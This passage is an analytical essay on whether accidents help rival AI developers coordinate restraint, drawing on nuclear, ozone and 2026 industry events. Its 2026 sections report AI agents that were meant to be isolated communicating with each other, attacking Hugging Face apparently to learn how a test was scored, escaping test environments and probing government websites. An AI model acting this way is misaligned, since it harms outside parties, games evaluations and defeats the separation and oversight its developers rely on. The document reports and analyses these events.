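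Reactor safety may also have needed less coordination than an AI race does, because a country that protects its own reactors against floods benefits whether or not other countries do the same. The plan was voluntary, but the IAEA lists safety measures that its members took after assessing their plants.

### Two armed rivals after a near-catastrophe

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the past case most like a race between two AI developers. The Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States answered with a naval blockade. After nearly two weeks in which either side might have started a nuclear war, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles.

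Both governments knew how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was, and each knew that the other knew, but some of the danger stayed hidden. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, although they did not know how many nuclear weapons were already in Cuba. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes four Soviet submarines whose commanders had authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow. The Soviet side had been told that the US navy would drop practice depth charges, but nobody told the submarines, and one captain believed he was under attack before he agreed to wait for instructions.

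In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. The Option Space describes these agreements as a basis for later ones, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972.

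The hotline is a plain case of coordination, because it is useful only if both sides maintain it, and neither gains by abandoning it while the other keeps it. It also made messages between the leaders faster and harder to miss. It would not have helped the submarine captain, though, because the message he needed had reached Moscow but was not passed on to him. Companies and governments in an AI race could fail in the same way if their leaders agree on what an accident means but their own staff never hear of the agreement.

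The test ban required actual restraint, since a side that stopped testing alone could fall behind. But atmospheric tests are hard to hide, so each side would soon have known if the other was still conducting them. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race, a firm that learns quickly of a rival's actions can stop without fear of losing much ground. The treaty also left both sides free to keep testing underground.

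The Cuban missile crisis plausibly made both leaders more willing to restrain themselves and more confident that the other would too. But the order of events does not prove this. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and people in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout from the tests. Both sides also kept building weapons after the 1963 test ban. Sagdeev and Cochran recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that by the early 1980s tensions were again at their highest since the crisis. Even if the shared scare changed expectations, the change covered only part of the rivalry and did not last.

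### The ozone hole and the price of restraint

The ozone hole was a scientific finding rather than a single harmful event, and it shows what a public signal can do once restraint requires little sacrifice. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Option Space recounts that the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The world has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

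Several things had changed besides the evidence. The chemical company DuPont had developed alternatives it could sell at a profit and had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations. Even the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, pushed for a strong treaty.

In the notation of the race, substitutes raise the danger level θ by reducing what a country gains from continuing while others stop (T − R). The treaty's trade sanctions reduced that gain further, and the reduction grew as more countries joined, because a country that stayed out had fewer places to trade. The sanctions were therefore designed to make restraint a strategic complement, and they could work even on countries that had no view about the ozone layer.

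Without the discovery of the ozone hole, DuPont's alternatives to CFCs might have stayed a minor product, so the discovery probably mattered. But the case doesn't show that public evidence of danger is enough to produce restraint. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, contrasts the Montreal Protocol with climate change, a slow crisis in which action has remained difficult despite fairly clear scientific consensus. Governments all know about that danger, and know that the others know, but for many of them restraint is still expensive.

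### Five conditions and a handful of cases

From Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and several epidemics, The Option Space derives five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot, a term it also uses for alarming scientific findings:

- an institution with technical expertise that can bring states together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
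- political interests that favour cooperation
- solutions that are ready to use

Some of these conditions held during the COVID-19 pandemic, but agreement was slow. The World Health Organization already existed, and the harm reached every country. But governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

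After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within a year, even though nuclear war never happened, no international agency brought them together, and they remained enemies. Two rivals may need fewer favorable conditions to reach an agreement than a hundred governments do. If so, agreement would also be easier in an AI race with few developers.

One of the conditions, that the rivals' political interests favour an agreement, is also hard to test, because an observer can always infer it from the agreement itself. The observer would have to judge those interests *before* the accident to avoid this circular reasoning. Five conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 32 ways, far more than the number of cases, so many other lists would fit the same history. The Option Space itself calls its list a rough map and not a predictive model.

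It chose its cases partly because writers on AI governance often mention them, and the five in the table above are famous for the same reason. An accident that led to a treaty is more likely to become famous than one that rivals ignored. A fairer test would start from a complete list of serious accidents in some industry and measure how often joint restraint followed. It would also need to count agreements that states reached without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty.

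The evidence from the five cases is not enough to separate an accident's strategic effect from its effect on beliefs about danger. Doing so would require records, from before and after the event, of what each rival expected the others to do. Memoirs and minutes might contain such evidence for the Cuban crisis, and a historian could look for decisions that changed only after one side learned that the other was also alarmed.

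Applying these cases to AI adds more uncertainty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews common objections to the analogy, including that private companies play a large part in AI and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the atomic bomb's after Hiroshima. The cause of an AI accident may also be harder to establish than the source of radioactive fallout. The system's behaviour, its operator's choices and an outside attacker could all have contributed, and a developer that wants to keep racing can blame whichever factor does not apply to its own systems.

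INPO may be the most useful precedent for AI companies, but the National Commission saw obstacles to copying it even in the oil industry. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities, guard it from competitors, and would need assurance that joint safety work did not break antitrust law. AI companies face much the same problems, and they also compete for the same customers. They depend on each other's safety only if an accident at one company threatens them all. If the public blames only the company that had the accident, its rivals may gain business.

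## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down in 2026

Historians have little evidence of what rivals expected of each other before and after Chernobyl or the Cuban Missile Crisis. The evidence is better for the AI race of 2026, because the heads of leading companies publicly discussed slowing down together both before and after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By December, OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had put off training its next model. But this case has no control group either, and AI progress sped up in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much the accident contributed to these decisions.

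### What developers had offered before the accident

In January, six months before the disclosure, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic conditionally offered to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model starts from these offers. A developer that makes such an offer sincerely prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T), so its danger level θ is already above 0, but it lacks confidence in its rivals.

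In early June, Anthropic asked for a way to act on such offers. Quartz (2026) describes a blog post in which Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, proposed a mechanism for leading developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause work on the most capable AI systems. They proposed it because they thought AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, which they called "full recursive self-improvement", and not in response to an accident.

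According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic added that one company could more easily pause alone, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic thought a pause could hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

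If these offers were sincere, the accident cannot have created the two companies' wish for joint restraint. Insincere offers would have looked the same, because a developer that keeps racing still gains when its rivals hold back. The accident could still raise developers' estimates of the danger or make them more confident that the others meant what they said. It could also give governments a reason to change developers' incentives.

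### An accident that every developer could see

In July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and in August published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

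Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is not reassuring, because a group of agents with the same goals and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

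After 21 July it was common knowledge among developers that the attack had happened, but they could still disagree about what it meant. The argument for mutual restraint depends on evidence of a shared danger. Rivals could instead blame the attack on a poor test environment at OpenAI and hope to gain its customers.

Amodei called it a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He was asking rivals to treat the accident as a signal of shared danger. Because his essay was widely read, each rival also knew that the others had read the request.

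The attack was also evidence of what OpenAI's agents could do. A rival that had believed it was well ahead might have concluded that it wasn't. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this can lead the rival to cut corners if a small lead is enough to win the race.

### From an employees' statement to two essays

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

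The statement does not mention the attack on Hugging Face. It raises the same concern Anthropic had raised in June, that AI will speed up AI research beyond human control, and it attributes the lack of restraint to pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The statement's date alone is therefore poor evidence that the accident caused it.

The statement is better evidence of what its signatories thought a public statement could do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Many of the signatories had probably known for some time that colleagues elsewhere were worried, and the public list made their concern common knowledge. However, most signatories do not decide how fast their companies move, and those who commented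 did so in a personal capacity.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the incident. The other, which he put first, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
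- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would match it, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepts that the shift to safety will require sacrifices but thinks they are worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

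The commitment that Altman matched covers inspection, not speed, so both companies could keep it and develop as fast as before. It still matters for the race because inspectors could tell rivals sooner whether a company had slowed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, getting such news faster makes endless racing less likely but also tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes the second step difficult. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and Constantin reports that he wanted a waiver. An antitrust suit followed on 18 September, six days after the essay. Companies that are afraid to negotiate can still announce restraint and hope that their rivals respond. But announcements are a poor way to settle how much restraint is enough, and groups in Barrett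 and Dannenberg's experiments usually failed when they did not know how much was enough. The legal risk also gives chief executives a reason never to say that they are slowing down because they expect their rivals to do the same.

After the accident, the clearest step between the United States and China was toward a hotline for reporting incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and Amodei later applauded the effort. As with the hotline after the Cuban crisis and the early-warning treaty after Chernobyl, governments began with a measure that does not require either side to slow down.

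The Chinese government may also consider how the American proposals would affect its position. Amodei wants talks with China, but he also wants to keep US export controls. He supports three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as ways to restrain China. The Chinese government could see an offer to slow down together while these controls stay in place as an offer to stay behind the United States.

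On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to pace the most capable systems. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

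In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. This is hard to reconcile with his position in January unless more competitors would now have to pause. A pause among American companies may be negotiable, but if Chinese developers must pause too, Amodei has little hope that they would. In the delay announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On his view, American companies can hold back for roughly that long before losing their lead.

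Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is far too little. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both men see one game among American companies and another between countries, but they disagree about whether restraint in the first is enough.

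### What the companies did

OpenAI acted first. In August, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, the company paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes the pause as affecting only some training.

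OpenAI's improvements were not sufficient, and its agents escaped again in September, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the new pause to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its most powerful models, and gave no date for resuming. Four days later it released a new model with a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026).

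Anthropic announced its own measures in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- The company delayed *pretraining* its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches.
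- It reassigned dozens of engineers and researchers from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and more than 100 others are now following.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving later ones.

Other evidence from the autumn suggests that developers were moving fast. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted four new Gemini models from Google DeepMind in the seven weeks to 18 November (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2.

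The pauses may have been real despite these releases, because companies train a model well before they release it, and a pause in training may not affect release dates for months. But releases bring in revenue and users, and each one gives rivals reason to think the race is continuing. A developer that wanted others to believe it was showing restraint would have had reason to hold back some releases, as Anthropic says it did.

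The size of the steps matters too. The theory of the earlier sections treats restraint and racing as two distinct actions, while these companies mostly did a little less of the same thing. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how far Anthropic's measures and the proposed law would delay two milestones, if companies applied the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
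|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The six-week delay in pretraining, by contrast, sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the nominal delay, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. The pretraining delay has less effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model and slows the use of one model to help build the next.

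Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays alone for six weeks may lose much of its lead over a rival, while the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability only a few days later. That is close to the worst combination for safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that moving researchers to safety work also sets a company back, and it might matter more than the delay.

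### Whether the calls serve the companies that make them

Many critics explain the calls without reference to danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. Karpf therefore doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but works as a moat, a barrier that protects a business from competitors. Before the incident, David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda". To Vima reports that he worries this agenda could lead to a ban on open-source models, which are far cheaper to use.

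A leader's call to slow down deserves some suspicion because the leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down by the same amount. Mutual restraint is therefore worth more to the leader than to the others, whatever the danger. Suppose that the danger alone would put θ at 0.2 for each of two developers, and that freezing the ranking adds 0.3 for the leader and subtracts 0.3 for the follower. θ is then 0.5 for the leader and −0.1 for the follower. Mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium with both at 0.2, but now the follower prefers to race even if it is certain that the leader will slow down. A leader's interest in slowing down can therefore make an agreement harder to reach as well as harder to trust.

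By this reasoning, a follower's support is better evidence of fear than a leader's. If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, Altman's reply should be stronger evidence than Amodei's essay. But Altman and Musk may also see themselves as incumbents, with a shared interest in keeping out new companies and cheap open models. Rules that require expensive audits would suit all of them. If the established companies are acting out of self-interest, they should support rules that burden newcomers most and resist limits on their own computing power or research.

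Developers may also have a simpler commercial motive for slowing down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, developers now lose less by slowing down. In the notation of the race, T − R falls and θ rises without any news about danger, much as substitutes for CFCs made it easier to protect the ozone layer. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had dipped below their first offer price the week before, but it does not suggest that investors expected Anthropic to lose the race because of a six-week delay.

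Self-interest existed before July, so it cannot by itself explain why the calls became stronger afterwards, though it may have grown. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering in June and was listed by late November. A reputation for caution could be worth more to a company that has to reassure public investors. A developer that slows down to protect its business still reduces the danger as much as one that slows down by the same amount out of fear.

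### What rivals learned about danger and about each other

If the public-signal theory is right, part of the response came from the accident's effect on what developers expected of each other. Amodei's explanation offers little direct support for this. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the incident and faster progress, and both are about danger, not about Anthropic having become more confident in its rivals. But he also had a legal reason to keep quiet about such confidence, and the second and third steps of his plan would make no sense without some confidence in rivals.

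The second cause, faster progress, has an uncertain effect on the race. In the LessWrong model from the first section, if a loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, raising the risk from 10% to 18% increases θ from 0 to about one half. But AI that can improve itself also makes winning more valuable, and if that value doubles at the same time, θ stays at about 0. An accident may raise the estimated risk without making winning more valuable, so it gives developers a clearer reason for restraint than faster progress does, unless it also impresses them with what the agents can do.

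Amodei also mentions a change unrelated to the accident. He thought the pause others called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making powerful AI safe. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If developers can now use the time well, mutual restraint is worth more to them (R rises), and θ rises too.

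There were other public signals too. Trent recounts that days before the first essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Anyone who dates developers' change of mind to the summer of 2026 has to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of these other signals.

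A change of behaviour alone cannot show whether a developer has revised its view of the danger or of its rivals. Suppose two developers each put the danger at 0.4 and their rival's chance of restraining at 50%, so restraint is worth 0.1 less than racing to both. After an accident, the first raises its estimate of the danger to 0.8 and expects the same of its rival as before. The second leaves its estimate at 0.4 but now thinks its rival 70% likely to restrain. Both slow down. Then the rival releases a powerful new model, and each developer lowers its confidence in the rival by 20 percentage points:

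| | Estimate of danger | Confidence in rival after the release | Advantage of restraint after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that learned about the danger | 0.8 | 30% | +0.1 |
| Developer that learned about its rival | 0.4 | 50% | −0.1 |

After a rival launches a model, a developer that believes the danger is great will keep restraining itself, while one that was counting on rivals to slow down will go back to racing. Developers' behavior after a launch is therefore one way to tell the two effects apart. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic went ahead with its delay although Google DeepMind had released one model after another. This fits a belief that the danger is great better than a belief that rivals will slow down, but Anthropic may also have thought it could wait six weeks and keep its lead.

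OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence about expectations. A company whose agents have escaped has reasons to stop them whatever its competitors do, because it faces lawsuits, damage to its systems and a loss of customers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's delay is a better test because Amodei wrote that no incident at Anthropic had caused it. But the delay came four months after the disclosure, and he justified it by the need for better security and alignment.

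A second way to separate the effects is to compare developers with different experience. A company that had already seen its own agents misbehave had less to learn about the danger from the Hugging Face attack. It should therefore have responded less if the accident worked mainly through beliefs about danger, whereas experience should have mattered little if the accident worked mainly through expectations. Anthropic had seen similar incidents and still responded strongly, which is slight evidence for expectations. But its incidents were less severe, and the scale on which OpenAI's agents worked together may have been new even to Anthropic.

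The most informative event would be one from which developers learned something about a rival but nothing about AI. For example, inspectors might confirm that a competitor had kept to its waiting period for six months. A developer concerned only with the danger would have no reason to change its plans, but one that had kept going because it distrusted its rivals would become more willing to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry, so researchers may soon have confirmations of this kind to study.

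Even then, rivals might copy each other for reasons that have little to do with trust. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made the difference. Those companies then become interested in the practices because they fear losing staff, which is a change in payoffs. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which draws others into a faster race as well as better practices. He also considers the "top" in this race woefully inadequate.

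OpenAI's records could provide a further comparison, because the escapes were a private signal from May to July, by Yudkowsky and colleagues' dating. If OpenAI's managers were alarmed in June but kept racing because they thought rivals would not slow down, and then changed course once everybody knew, publicity mattered. The date of the first pause is not quite clear. Heath and ABC News reported it on 18 August, but Le Recul counts two pauses within ten weeks, which would put the first in mid-July, before the disclosure, in which case it could not have been a response to publicity.

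The best evidence would be forecasts that managers wrote down at the time. If managers at Google DeepMind or Anthropic estimated in early July planning documents how likely OpenAI was to accept a joint slowdown, and later revised that figure, a researcher could compare the change with the same managers' estimates of the danger. Evaluators with employee-level access could start collecting such forecasts now, at several companies and at regular intervals, so that they exist before the next accident.
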